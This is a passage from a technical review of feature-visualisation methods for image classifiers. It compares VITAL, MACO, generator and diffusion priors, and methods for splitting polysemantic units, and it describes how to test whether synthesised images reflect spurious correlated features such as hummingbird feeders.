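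The full objective for a class picture adds the losses from several layers to weak penalties on total variation and the size of pixel values, but it has no term for the class score. In a ResNet-50, each penultimate unit is the average of one map in the last stage, and sorting the map's values does not change their average. An image that exactly matches the targets in that stage therefore gives every unit its average activation over the references, and every class its average score. This is how VITAL can reach a high score for the intended class without maximising any score or activation. For the same reason, the invented flower unit would reach only about 6, its average on hummingbird photographs, whereas activation maximisation might drive it to 20.

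### The choice of reference images

VITAL uses 50 random training photographs as references for each class. CLIP recognised 57.6% of the images synthesised from the ResNet-50 with five references, 66.6% with 50 and 65.7% with 100. It recognised 61.6% when the references came from the test set. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other classes to the references, CLIP's recognition rate fell to 47.3%, though the ResNet-50 still classified 99.9% of the images correctly.

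Photographs of the target class also show its usual background. Based on Neuhaus and colleagues' counts for "hummingbird", a random sample of 50 training photographs would include seven or eight with a visible feeder and about as many with part of one. The average lists therefore include some activation from feeders, and the loss rewards the image for reproducing it whether or not the classifier uses feeders to recognise hummingbirds.

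For a hidden unit, the references are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph. These patches may also contain irrelevant background, such as grass under the birds in the top patches for a unit that detects beaks. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation in the earlier layers by its relevance to the unit, as estimated by layer-wise relevance propagation, and matches the distributions of the products. If the grass contributes nothing to the unit, its products are zero and the loss no longer rewards it, but if the unit does respond to grass, the relevance is positive and the grass stays in the synthesised image.

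For class outputs, relevance weighting is optional. In the supplement to *VITAL*, the image for "agaric" made without it shows a whole mushroom. With it, the image shows mainly the cap and the colour of the spores, which suggests that the classifier relies little on the stem. The weighting makes the image harder to recognise but better evidence about the classifier.

### How VITAL compares with the other methods

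Görgün and colleagues generated images for every ImageNet class, from three random starts per class. The table gives the percentage of these images that the classifier itself and CLIP each assigned to the right class.

| Method | ResNet-50, classifier | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-L-32, classifier | ViT-L-32, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3 | 6.7 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 24.9 | 17.5 |
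| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 89.6 | 56.0 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 65.8 |

The figures for MACO are hard to reconcile with those of Fel and colleagues, who found that six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of MACO's images for a ResNet50V2. The networks and settings differed, and settings can have a large effect. When Görgün and colleagues raised the resolution of MACO's images from 224 to 1,024 pixels, the ResNet-50's accuracy on them fell from 29.4% to 2.1%. VITAL's lead with CLIP is probably too large for settings alone to explain.

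People also found VITAL's images easier to name. In some tasks of a study with 58 participants, people described an image in their own words. The median similarity between description and class name, measured with a text encoder, was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion. In another task, participants rated how closely an image for a hidden unit resembled the patches that activate the unit most. VITAL scored highest here too, but it uses such patches as references, so a high rating partly reflects that it copied them.

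A second study, with 42 people, is a fairer test because participants had to predict the network's behaviour on partly covered photographs. For class outputs, they were right 100% of the time with VITAL and DeepInversion, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with Fourier images. For hidden units, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with Fourier. These gaps are small, and the study covered only four class outputs and nine hidden units. The class percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method, which would mean VITAL beat MACO by three answers.

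VITAL and MACO differ more clearly in how strongly their images activate hidden units. For 90 units, Görgün and colleagues compared synthesised images with the 50 real images that excited each unit most. VITAL's images activated the unit more strongly than the real images in about 56% of comparisons, and MACO's did so in about 26%, even though MACO maximises activation and VITAL does not.

VITAL has trouble with complex scenes, such as "ambulance" and "vacuum cleaner". Its loss ignores where values occur in a feature map, so only the deeper layers, whose units cover large areas of the image, can keep parts in their proper arrangement. The ResNet-50 image of a Persian cat and the ViT-L-32 image of a husky had unrealistic structure, and the scorpion and water snake were not clearly visible in the ViT-L-32 images. In the second study, participants also had little confidence in some of the images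 of hidden units.

References can also separate the features a polysemantic unit responds to. *VITAL*'s supplement describes dividing 1,000 patches into groups with k-means and making one image from 50 patches of each group. In the ResNet-50, this gave separate images of a burrito and a dog's body for unit 485, a mattress and a race car for unit 909, and an abacus and a bell pepper for unit 1431. Unit 1524 gave a submarine, a lotion bottle and a bulbul (a songbird). The choice of group constrains the image much as a class would, since references that show bell peppers lead to a bell pepper. The image alone is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to peppers, and one should also measure how strongly it activates the unit.

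### A learned generator

The generator that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016 takes 4,096 numbers in the format of CaffeNet's fc6 activations and turns them into an image. Its training rewarded it for reconstructing ImageNet photographs from their fc6 activations and for producing images that another network could not tell from real ones. With $G$ for the generator and $y$ for its input code, the synthesis maximises

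$$h_j(G(y)) - \lambda\,\|y\|$$

The search changes only the code, using gradients passed back through the fixed classifier and generator, so it can only reach images that the generator can produce. It also keeps each number in the code between zero and three standard deviations of the corresponding unit's activations on real photographs.

The generator affects an image's layout as well as its texture. When Nguyen and colleagues used generators trained on convolutional layers, the images often consisted of repeated fragments, while generators trained on fully connected layers produced coherent objects. The images were best for CaffeNet and worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50.

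Three new networks were trained to test whether the generator or the classifier determines what the synthesised image looks like. Each learned 2,000 classes, half of them ordinary ImageNet classes and half copies modified by cutting the photographs into quarters and shuffling them, swapping the colour channels, or blurring. With the same generator, the images for the modified classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail. The generator could therefore produce images that matched a classifier's classes even when those classes looked very different from the photographs the generator was trained on.

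In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues investigated why the synthesised images of some classes lacked a complete, typical object. They took the canonical photographs, which show the whole object in a standard view, out of five such classes and put them into a separate new class for each. Canonical photographs made up 2% of "school bus", 3% of "tabby cat", 4% of "Irish terrier", 6% of "hartebeest" and 18% of "cup", compared with 31% of "table lamp" and 49% of "brambling", whose synthesised images had come out well. The researchers used data augmentation to bring each of the ten resulting classes up to about 1,300 images, then trained a new network on all 1,005 classes.

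The outputs for the canonical classes now gave images of an entire bus, with wheels and windows, and a standing terrier. The outputs for the remaining photographs still gave close-ups and patches of fur. The generator could already draw a whole bus, so the earlier images lacked one because of what the classifier had learned from its training photographs.

The experiment is less informative about the opposite error, in which the generator adds an object that the classifier does not need. Training the new network to distinguish canonical buses from other buses encouraged it to learn the whole vehicle, which training an ordinary classifier may not do. Its canonical bus class also came from only about 26 different photographs. Since both groups of images contained buses, the experiment could not show whether the generator would draw a bus for a classifier that responds only to the road.

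### A diffusion model

*Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) synthesises images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by a text prompt. The method adjusts the numbers that represent a word in the prompt until the resulting images raise a class probability or a unit's activation. Each optimisation step uses new noise so that the prompt works for many images. To limit the computation needed for the gradient, the method uses a fast version of the diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps.

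For CaffeNet's "bee" output, DiffExplainer produced flowers without bees, while Nguyen and colleagues' older generator produced bees. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer produced dogs, snow and trees without a sled, and for "flagpole", a US flag without a pole. Pennisi and colleagues argue that the older generator can only reproduce the kinds of image it was trained on, where bees and flowers appear together. Both methods used the same classifier, so the difference must come from the prior or from how the search used it.

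DiffExplainer's picture is not necessarily the more faithful one, because the search sometimes gets stuck in a local optimum, depending on the random start, and a prompt near "flower" might be one. If CaffeNet does label the flowers as a bee, then flowers can be enough for that label, but bees may still affect it.

For hidden units, Pennisi and colleagues added the class constraint $\log P_t$ to the unit's activation. They still expected the class object to be missing from the image whenever the unit responds to a spurious feature. They therefore used a segmentation model to measure how much of each image the object covered, and labelled a unit spurious if the average over ten images fell below a threshold.

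Pennisi and colleagues compared these labels with Singla and Feizi's annotations for the five most important units of each of 90 classes. For animals, the labels and annotations agreed on more than 80% of units in classes where all five units were core or all five were spurious. Agreement fell to about 50% in classes with both kinds. Pennisi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the annotations, but a diffusion model could also cause it by adding the object to a background or omitting it from a close-up of one of its parts.

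### Choosing a prior

Fel et al. and Görgün et al. both avoid generative models because nobody can tell which parts of a generated image come from the classifier. VITAL's reference photographs raise a milder version of this problem. For example, a feeder in a synthesised hummingbird image probably came from the photographs if it disappears when the references contain no feeders and the hummingbird score hardly changes.

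With a strong prior, a missing object is more informative than a visible one. A generator trained on photographs of bees readily draws a bee, so a bee in the image is weak evidence that the classifier needs one. If the image has no bee and the classifier still labels it "bee", something else in the image was sufficient for that label. With a weak prior, a recognisable beak is good evidence that the classifier responds to beaks, but an unreadable image gives almost no evidence of what the classifier has learned.

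| Purpose | Prior to use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legible picture of a class | VITAL with about 50 photographs of the class | The photographs may supply the background and parts of the object |
| Legible picture of one kind of content in a shared unit | VITAL with relevance weighting and patches of that content | The patches decide what appears, even if the unit responds weakly |
| Evidence about the classifier | MACO or weighted Fourier optimisation, with a DiffExplainer image for comparison | The first image may be unreadable, and the second may contain objects the classifier does not need |
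| No training data, classifier with batch normalisation | DeepInversion with a batch of about 64 images | Colours and backgrounds may be artefacts |
| No training data, classifier without batch normalisation | MACO with magnitudes from any natural photographs, or a ready-made diffusion model | MACO may repeat patterns, and the diffusion model may add content of its own |

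## Splitting a shared unit before synthesis

One can divide a shared unit into parts that each respond to one kind of content and synthesise an image for each part, instead of using a constraint to select one class. For a unit that responds to lipstick and wild boars, this should give one image of lipstick and one of a boar, with no class score in the objective. VITAL's groups of reference patches also separate such contents, but they prescribe what the image should contain, whereas splitting methods look for the parts inside the network.

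### Grouping images by the whole layer's activations

The simplest approach groups the photographs that excite the unit and treats each group as a separate feature. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, applied it to a layer with 2,048 feature maps near the end of Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier. They used 130 random photographs per class and averaged each map over its positions, so each photograph became a vector $h$ of 2,048 numbers. For each unit they took four steps:

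1. Take the 100 photographs that excite the unit most.
2. Merge the closest vectors into clusters until the remaining clusters are further apart than a chosen threshold, which gives the number of clusters.
3. Run k-means with that number, then remove outliers and any cluster with fewer than five photographs.
4. Average the vectors in each remaining cluster and scale the average to length one.

The result is a concept vector $v$. The product $v \cdot h$ is a weighted sum of the activations $h$, so gradient ascent can maximise it in the same way as it maximises a single unit's activation.

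Unit 35 responds to apples and sports scenes, and a net-like pattern dominates three of its top photographs. With a threshold of 15, the procedure found three clusters but discarded the net cluster because it had fewer than five photographs. Only 52 of the 100 photographs remained. The image synthesised for the whole unit was unreadable. The image for the apple direction showed round shapes with the hollow around an apple's stem, and the sports image showed large green areas like playing fields. Neither direction represents the nets, although nets also activate the unit.

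The threshold also affects how many parts a unit splits into. Unit 1 responds to underwater scenes, much like the fc6 unit with the turtles and divers. It split into scuba divers and general scenes such as coral, but a higher threshold merged the two. For unit 35, thresholds between about 16 and 28 give two clusters instead of three.

Eight people, three of them experts, judged the photographs that best matched the concept vectors. They always identified the one photograph that came from a different group, and agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. O'Mahony and colleagues also found that photographs match their concept vector much better than they match the unit's own axis. This is partly guaranteed for the photographs in the cluster, because the average of a set of vectors, scaled to length one, has a higher average dot product with them than any other vector of length one.

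A concept vector may also depend very little on the unit it came from. Suppose the unit's average activation in a cluster is 3 and each of the other 2,047 units averages 0.5. The average vector then has a length of about 22.8, and the unit contributes less than 2% of $v \cdot h$ for the average photograph. An image could match the apple direction almost perfectly without activating unit 35 at all. The direction represents everything the photographs in the cluster have in common, including their backgrounds, so one should measure the original unit's activation on the finished image.

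### Grouping images by what drove the unit

A more specific approach compares only the inputs that made the unit respond. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, did this for the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. For each of the 100 photographs that most excite unit $j$, they computed

$$R_i = q_i\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial q_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the layer below. If the connection is linear, $R_i$ is the lower unit's activation times its weight, so it is that unit's contribution to $h_j$. K-means then divides the 100 lists of contributions into two groups. The centre of each group defines a "virtual" unit, and a new image belongs to the virtual unit whose centre is nearest to its own contributions.

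One ResNet unit responds to vegetation on the horizon, and some of the photographs that activate it most also contain airplanes or boats. These objects change the activations of the whole layer, so clustering by activation can separate the photographs even though the unit responds to the same thing in all of them. Clustering by contribution mostly avoids this because it ignores objects that don't affect the unit.

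To compare the two approaches, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each photograph to the part that mattered for the unit and measured distances between the crops with CLIP. In a good grouping, crops are close to others in their group and far from those in other groups. Grouping by contributions gave better separation than grouping by activations in all three networks, whether there were two, three, four or five groups. The separation came close to that of groups formed from the crops with DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels, which Dreyer and colleagues used as the ideal.

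In the ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 units became clearly more coherent when split in two. One of them, unit 1381, responds to printed letters and orcas. O'Mahony and colleagues, by contrast, found some polysemanticity in most of the units they examined. They used a different network and a different measure, so the figures do not establish a general rate of polysemanticity.

Contributions can also produce a misleading split. If many of the top photographs show one class, those photographs may be so similar that k-means puts that class in one group and everything else in the other. This happened with lacewings for unit 614 and buckeyes for unit 1055. Two groups are too few for units such as 1177, which seems to respond to three kinds of content.

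### Rewriting the weights

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) turned the groups into actual units. They worked on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, where each channel produces one feature map, and used class labels to find channels to split.

A channel is relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the class score on more than 75% of the class's training photographs. This is strict, since an equal share among 2,048 channels would be about 0.05%. A channel relevant to two classes may respond to a single feature they share, such as one common to several dog breeds. Hesse and colleagues therefore average the contributions from the layer below over each class's photographs. They count the channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the two averages is below 0.5.

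They chose these thresholds by hand. To support the 0.5 threshold, they report that almost all class pairs below it are far apart in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. Their main example, channel 1660, is relevant to "digital clock" and "cauliflower" with a similarity of 0.47, so it only just qualifies.

Splitting a channel requires three copies of it. The clock copy drops the weights from lower channels that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the cauliflower copy drops those that matter mainly for clocks. The shared copy keeps only the weights that belong to neither class in particular. Adding the clock and cauliflower copies counts the shared weights twice, so the network subtracts the shared copy once, which restores the original activation exactly.

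*DUNE* (2026) describes a method that needs neither class labels nor a shared copy:

1. Collect the positions in the feature maps, or the image patches of a vision transformer, that excite the unit most.
2. Compute the contributions of the lower units at each position, scale each list to length one, and cluster the lists with HDBSCAN. This algorithm finds dense groups without a preset number and leaves out ambiguous points.
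3. Assign each of the unit's weights to the group or groups for which that input matters clearly more than for the others. If no group stands out, divide the weight equally among all the parts.
4. Add up the parts to recover the unit's original value.

A hypothetical channel with three inputs shows the difference between the two constructions. The inputs respond to digits, florets and rounded edges. A clock photograph gives them activations of 4, 0 and 2, and a cauliflower photograph gives 0, 3 and 2.

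| Unit | Weight from digits | Weight from florets | Weight from edges | Value on clock | Value on cauliflower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original channel | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Hesse, clock copy | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Hesse, cauliflower copy | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Hesse, shared copy (subtracted) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DUNE, clock part | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 9 | 1 |
| DUNE, cauliflower part | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |

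Hesse and colleagues measured each copy's activation as a percentage of the original's for the channels that met their criteria. On photographs of one class, the matching copy averaged 114% and the other copy −9%. On photographs of the other class, the figures were 125% and −21%. The shared copy stayed close to zero. If the averages cover the same photographs, the sum of the two main copies minus the shared copy should be 100%, but it is about 105% for one class and 104% for the other. Hesse and colleagues do not explain the difference.

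Hesse and colleagues do not report how many channels qualified or how accurate the network was after splitting, although splitting alone preserves the output. Their MACO image for channel 1660 contained cauliflower patterns and parts of digital clocks. After the split, each copy's image mostly showed one of the two, but faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock image. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the copies may still share weights that matter little for either class.

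### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder replaces the whole layer instead of splitting one unit. It learns a larger set of new units $f_i$, each with a direction $d_i$, so that

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

with only a few $f_i$ active at once. Training minimises the difference between the two sides, usually with a penalty or a fixed limit on the number of active units. The design follows the idea of superposition.

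To study one shared unit $j$ this way, one can look at entry $j$ of each direction. The product $f_i\, d_{ij}$ is the amount that new unit $i$ adds to the reconstructed activation of unit $j$. The new units that supply most of this activation should differ between photographs of lipstick and photographs of boars. The reconstruction is approximate, so part of the original unit's response may be missing.

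*DUNE* includes a comparison with several sparse autoencoders on a DINOv2 vision transformer, with eight times as many new units as original ones. Most of the autoencoders could use 20 units at a time. The table gives four percentages:

- The C-Score is the average similarity of the 100 images that excite a unit most, measured with the original network's own activations.
- SIM@1 is the correlation between a unit's activations on new images and a prediction based on a single named concept.
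- Accuracy is the classification accuracy with the new representation in place.
- $R^2$ is the share of variation in the original activations that the representation preserves.

| Representation | C-Score | SIM@1 | Accuracy | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 | 100 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 | 100 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
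| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3 | 99.97 |
| Vanilla autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6 | 47.8 |

The better autoencoders have much purer units than the original network but lose some accuracy. The JumpReLU version preserves almost everything, but its units are less coherent than the original network's. DUNE preserves the activations by construction and has the highest C-Score and SIM@1. Dividing the weights at random gave a C-Score of only 35.7, so having more units does not alone explain the improvement.

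The results for ConvNeXt V2, the only convolutional network in the comparison, are more mixed. DUNE raised the C-Score from 9.9 to 32.7, but SIM@1 hardly changed, from 18.2 to 18.5. The Matching Pursuit autoencoder reached a C-Score of 30.4 and a SIM@1 of 33.0, with accuracy almost unchanged at 86.7%. DUNE's exactness may therefore come with some loss of purity in a convolutional classifier.

Autoencoders also learn different directions from one training run to the next. The average similarity between matched directions from different runs was 13% for the vanilla version and 87% for the Archetypal one. Repeated runs of DUNE on the same data agreed at 92%. If an image is synthesized from one autoencoder unit, it is worth checking whether a second training run finds a similar unit.

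### Choosing a method for synthesis

The methods differ in how much they ask of the user and in whether their parts can be targets for activation maximisation.

| Method | Data for the split | Number of parts | Change to the network | Target for synthesis | How purity was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Mahony and colleagues | Photographs | Depends on a distance threshold | None | $v \cdot h$ | Eight people and distances between activations |
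| Dreyer and colleagues | Photographs | Set in advance, usually two | None | No explicit unit | CLIP distances between crops |
| Hesse and colleagues | Photographs with class labels | Two, plus a shared copy | Extra layer, same output | Either main copy | Activations on photographs of the two classes |
| *DUNE* | Photographs | Found by clustering | Extra layer, same output | Any part | The network's own activations, concept predictions and vision-language judges |
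| Sparse autoencoder | Photographs | Set for the whole layer | Approximate replacement | Any new unit | Same measures as DUNE |

In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues criticise earlier splitting methods for depending on a particular architecture and on manual choices such as a fixed number of clusters. HDBSCAN only partly answers this criticism, because it finds the number of clusters from the data but produces more of them when the minimum cluster size is smaller. In the experiments with DUNE, either this setting or the number of positions was adjusted to match the autoencoders in size.

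DUNE also needs much more computation. Splitting one layer of DINOv2 took 26 to 30 hours on one A100 GPU, using the 400,000 strongest activations per unit. But that sample covers more of the unit's range than 100 photographs do.

The comparison in *DUNE* describes concept vectors as virtual parts that do not allow direct feature visualisation. This is too strict, since O'Mahony and colleagues synthesised images for theirs. Even the groups in PURE could supply an objective. If the centre of a group has entries $r_i$ and the connection from the layer below is linear with weights $W_i$, one could maximise

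$$\sum_i r_i R_i = \sum_i (r_i W_i)\, q_i$$

This is the activation of a new unit with weights $r_i W_i$. This objective follows from the algebra, but Dreyer and colleagues showed only photographs and did not test it.

Maximising one part does not guarantee that the original unit responds. DUNE's parts can be negative, so an image might give one part a value of 10 and another −10, leaving the unit at zero. One should therefore record the original unit's activation and add it to the objective if it stays low.

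### Whether the groups reflect the classifier

Another objection to splitting is that the groups may reflect CLIP, the model that compared the images, rather than the classifier. Unit 271 in the ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the dogs in one group and the windmills in another, so the split is a success by CLIP's measure even though the unit may respond to a single feature. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether splitting should follow visual differences or differences in meaning to the classifier. Gupta and Kumar's index also uses CLIP, so it has the same weakness.

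Using the classifier's own activations removes the need for an external model but creates another bias. In one test of *DUNE*, directions taken from the centres of activation clusters reached a C-Score of 80.1, compared with 64.9 for DUNE. They had an advantage on this score because it measures similarity in the same space in which the clusters were formed. On SIM@1, which uses other vision-language models, they scored 25.7 and DUNE scored 34.1. When three vision-language models compared the top images in pairs, they ranked DUNE above the cluster directions but below a matrix factorisation method, even though that method preserved only 57% of the variation.

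Contributions from the layer below are the best basis for grouping, because they describe how the classifier activates the unit. But separate groups may not represent different features, since windmills and dogs' ears could excite the triangle unit through different lower units. Testing the unit on plain triangles, like the outline test for clocks and locks, would be a more direct way to check.

### Why a purer unit still needs a class constraint

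Splitting a penultimate unit does not change its weights to the classes. If its activation is the sum of two parts, $s_1$ and $s_2$, its contribution to class $c$ is

$$w_{cj}\, h_j = w_{cj}\, s_1 + w_{cj}\, s_2$$

For each class, both parts of a split unit have the same weight. Suppose a unit has weights of 0.5 to "digital clock" and 0.4 to "cauliflower". If an image raises the clock part to 10 and leaves the other part at zero, it adds 5 points to the clock score and 4 to the cauliflower score, although it shows no cauliflower. As with the unsplit unit, the objective does not control the other units, so it does not determine the class.

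Autoencoder units and concept vectors combine the class weights of many original units rather than taking them from a single unit. If an autoencoder unit has direction $d_i$ in the penultimate layer, its effective weight to class $c$ is $\sum_j w_{cj}\, d_{ij}$. The unit can therefore favour one class more clearly, but its training does not require this.

Even a unit with a single clear meaning may serve many classes. Dreyer and colleagues split one unit into "hairy dog" and "maze". The hairy-dog part is easier to interpret, but long hair is a feature of Afghan hounds, Maltese dogs, collies and many other breeds in ImageNet. An image for this part may look like one of them or like a mixture. To obtain an Afghan hound, the objective still needs a class term:

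$$s_1 + k\,z_t - R$$

Here $s_1$ is the hairy-dog part and $z_t$ is the score for "Afghan hound". The class term also rewards the maze part, $s_2$, whenever the unit's weight to the target is positive. With a weight of 0.4 and $k = 1$, each point of maze activation adds 0.4 to the objective. Subtracting $\beta \max(0, s_2)$, with $\beta$ above $k\,w_{tj}$, removes this reward without rewarding negative values of $s_2$.

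Both parts share the unit's weight, so the one to synthesise is the part with the higher average activation on photographs of the target class. If the hairy-dog part averages 5 on Afghan hounds and the maze part averages 0.2, the hairy-dog part is the right one for that class.

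## Testing whether the image shows the class or a correlated feature

A synthesised picture that a classifier labels "hummingbird" can serve as evidence for three different claims:

1. The classifier assigns the picture to the class "hummingbird".
2. The picture shows a hummingbird.
3. The classifier relies on the bird when it assigns that label.

Synthesis establishes only the first claim. The second depends on what people see in the image, so it would be false if they saw a feeder among red flowers. The third is about what happens to the label when the bird or its surroundings change, so testing it requires more images.

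In a well-known example from the Google blog post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) synthesised images of dumbbells from a network they had designed. The dumbbells in the images had muscular arms attached. They suggest that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Their prior only favoured images with the statistics of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels, so the arms probably reflect something the network learned.

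At least three kinds of classifier could produce such pictures. One might label a bare arm "dumbbell". Another might require a dumbbell but give a higher score when an arm is holding it. A third might require both the hand and the bar. Testing the classifier on a photograph of a dumbbell on the floor and one of an empty hand would help distinguish these cases, but the post reports no such test.

### Blind naming

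To test the second claim, researchers can show the image to people who don't know the target class and ask them to list everything they see. Someone who expects a hummingbird may find one in a blur of red and green. Asking for a free description is also safer than offering a choice of class names, because a list that includes "hummingbird" but not "bird feeder" biases people towards the class.

The second claim holds if most people mention a bird, although the bird may have come from a generative prior. If nobody mentions one, the claim fails, and the classifier evidently doesn't need a recognisable bird to assign the label.

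A second model can do the naming faster than people, but a model trained on the same photographs may make the same mistake. MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*. They gave four ImageNet classifiers the photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues had collected, which show an accompanying feature but no object of the class. The table gives the percentage of these photographs that each classifier still assigned to the class, for four of the six classes tested.

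| Class | What the photographs show | ResNet-50, older weights | ResNet-50, newer weights | ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hummingbird | feeders, red flowers | 60 | 37 | 93 | 33 |
| freight car | graffiti | 73 | 89 | 99 | 83 |
| koala | plants, trees | 48 | 51 | 48 | 39 |
| flagpole | US flags | 95 | 97 | 100 | 97 |

Checking one of these classifiers against another would almost never reveal a "flagpole" error, but checking against the ViT-B would reveal two in three "hummingbird" errors. Error rates are probably lower for ordinary photographs of flags and feeders, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose images that at least two of their own four classifiers had got wrong.

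CLIP learned from captions rather than ImageNet labels, so it makes different mistakes, but some of them would also lead to wrong judgements about whether an image shows the class. When Augustin and colleagues used CLIP as an ImageNet classifier, it labelled a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". It also labelled stone bridges "steel arch bridge", an error that affected 14% of ImageNet's validation images of viaducts. CLIP compares an image with the words of the class name, and an image can match the words without showing the object.

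Models that answer questions about images have similar problems. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched for real photographs in which such models report an object that isn't there. For three models and 380 kinds of object, they found more than 19,000 clusters of similar photographs, containing about 950,000 images. *SpurLens* (2025) uses the 100 classes of Neuhaus and colleagues to compare how well models recognise an object with and without a feature that often accompanies it. For "American alligator", the largest gap was 24.7 percentage points for Llama 3.2, with lily pads as the feature, and 4.0 points for Qwen2-VL, with turtles.

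Newer models may do better, but any model used as a judge should first pass a test on photographs that show only the suspected feature. If it labels photographs of empty feeders as hummingbirds, then the same label on a synthesised image is little evidence that the image shows a hummingbird.

### Finding the features that raise a class score

If people see both a bird and a feeder in the picture, the next step is to test whether the feeder alone can produce the label. Neuhaus and colleagues developed a way to search for such features in all 1,000 ImageNet classes and then confirm them on real photographs.

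Their search starts from contributions. For class $c$, write $u(x)$ for the list of all the penultimate units' contributions $w_{cj} h_j(x)$ on image $x$, and $\bar u$ for its average over the training images of the class. Principal component analysis finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in which these lists vary most among the images of that one class. The directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The part of the class score that belongs to direction $l$ is

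$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\; v_l \cdot \big(u(x) - \bar u\big)$$

and the parts add up to the whole score, apart from a constant:

$$z_c(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \sum_j \bar u_j + b_c$$

Suppose two units contribute 4 and 2 on average to the "hummingbird" score, and the first direction is (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with contributions of 7 and 6 differs from the average by 3 and 4. The dot product of this difference and the direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The direction's entries add up to 1.4, so this component adds 5 × 1.4 = 7 points to the score. That is the photograph's entire lead over the average photograph, because the difference lies exactly along the first direction.

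Each of these components belongs to one class by construction, which avoids a problem with shared units. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that some of the penultimate units Singla and Feizi studied have labels for several classes whose images look quite different. The components are also perpendicular, which makes them more likely to pick out different groups of training images. For "hummingbird", the five most important single units in Singla and Feizi's network responded to similar photographs, and none revealed the feeder.

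To see what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues synthesise an image that maximises $\alpha_l$. They start from uniform grey, so that nothing in the starting image suggests the class or its surroundings, and take 200 steps. They limit the total change to a Euclidean length of 30, which is about 0.08 per number, on a scale from 0 to 1, if spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 image. This limit prevents the extreme activations that make other synthesised images hard to read. The method requires a classifier trained to be robust to small pixel changes, since an ordinary one would produce only noise under these conditions.

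The objective contains one component of the score and not the score itself, so the classifier's confidence in the finished image is informative. If the image shows mainly a feeder and the classifier is confident that it is a hummingbird, the feeder component is enough to produce the label. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues synthesised images for the 128 components that varied most and kept the ten with the highest confidence. A researcher marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

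- The synthesised image mainly showed something that doesn't belong to the class.
- The five training images with the highest values of $\alpha_l$ all showed the same thing.
- Heatmaps of the image regions behind the component lay mostly outside the object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

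### Photographs with the feature but without the object

A synthesised feeder might still be an artefact of the optimisation, so Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that showed the feature without the object. They ranked the nine million OpenImages pictures by $\alpha_l$ and searched near the top. For each feature they examined closely, they found many misclassified photographs. The classifier labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala".

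The *Spurious ImageNet* test set covers 100 classes, with 75 photographs each. A photograph was included only if two people agreed that it showed the correlated feature but not the object itself, and at least two of four classifiers assigned it to the class.

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues then compare these photographs with ordinary test images of the class. They use the AUC, which measures how often a randomly chosen image of the object gets a higher class probability than a randomly chosen image of the feature alone. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. The table gives the average AUC over the 100 classes.

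| Classifier | Training before ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes | none | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | none | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | none | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ViT-L | CLIP, on two billion captioned images | 88.2% | 0.912 |
| EVA-G | several large datasets | 89.8% | 0.919 |

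ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. Pretraining on it helps, presumably because the network had to learn to tell a feeder from a hummingbird. But even the best model in the table ranks the feature above the object in about one pair in twelve, and flagpoles and bookshops remain difficult after pretraining.

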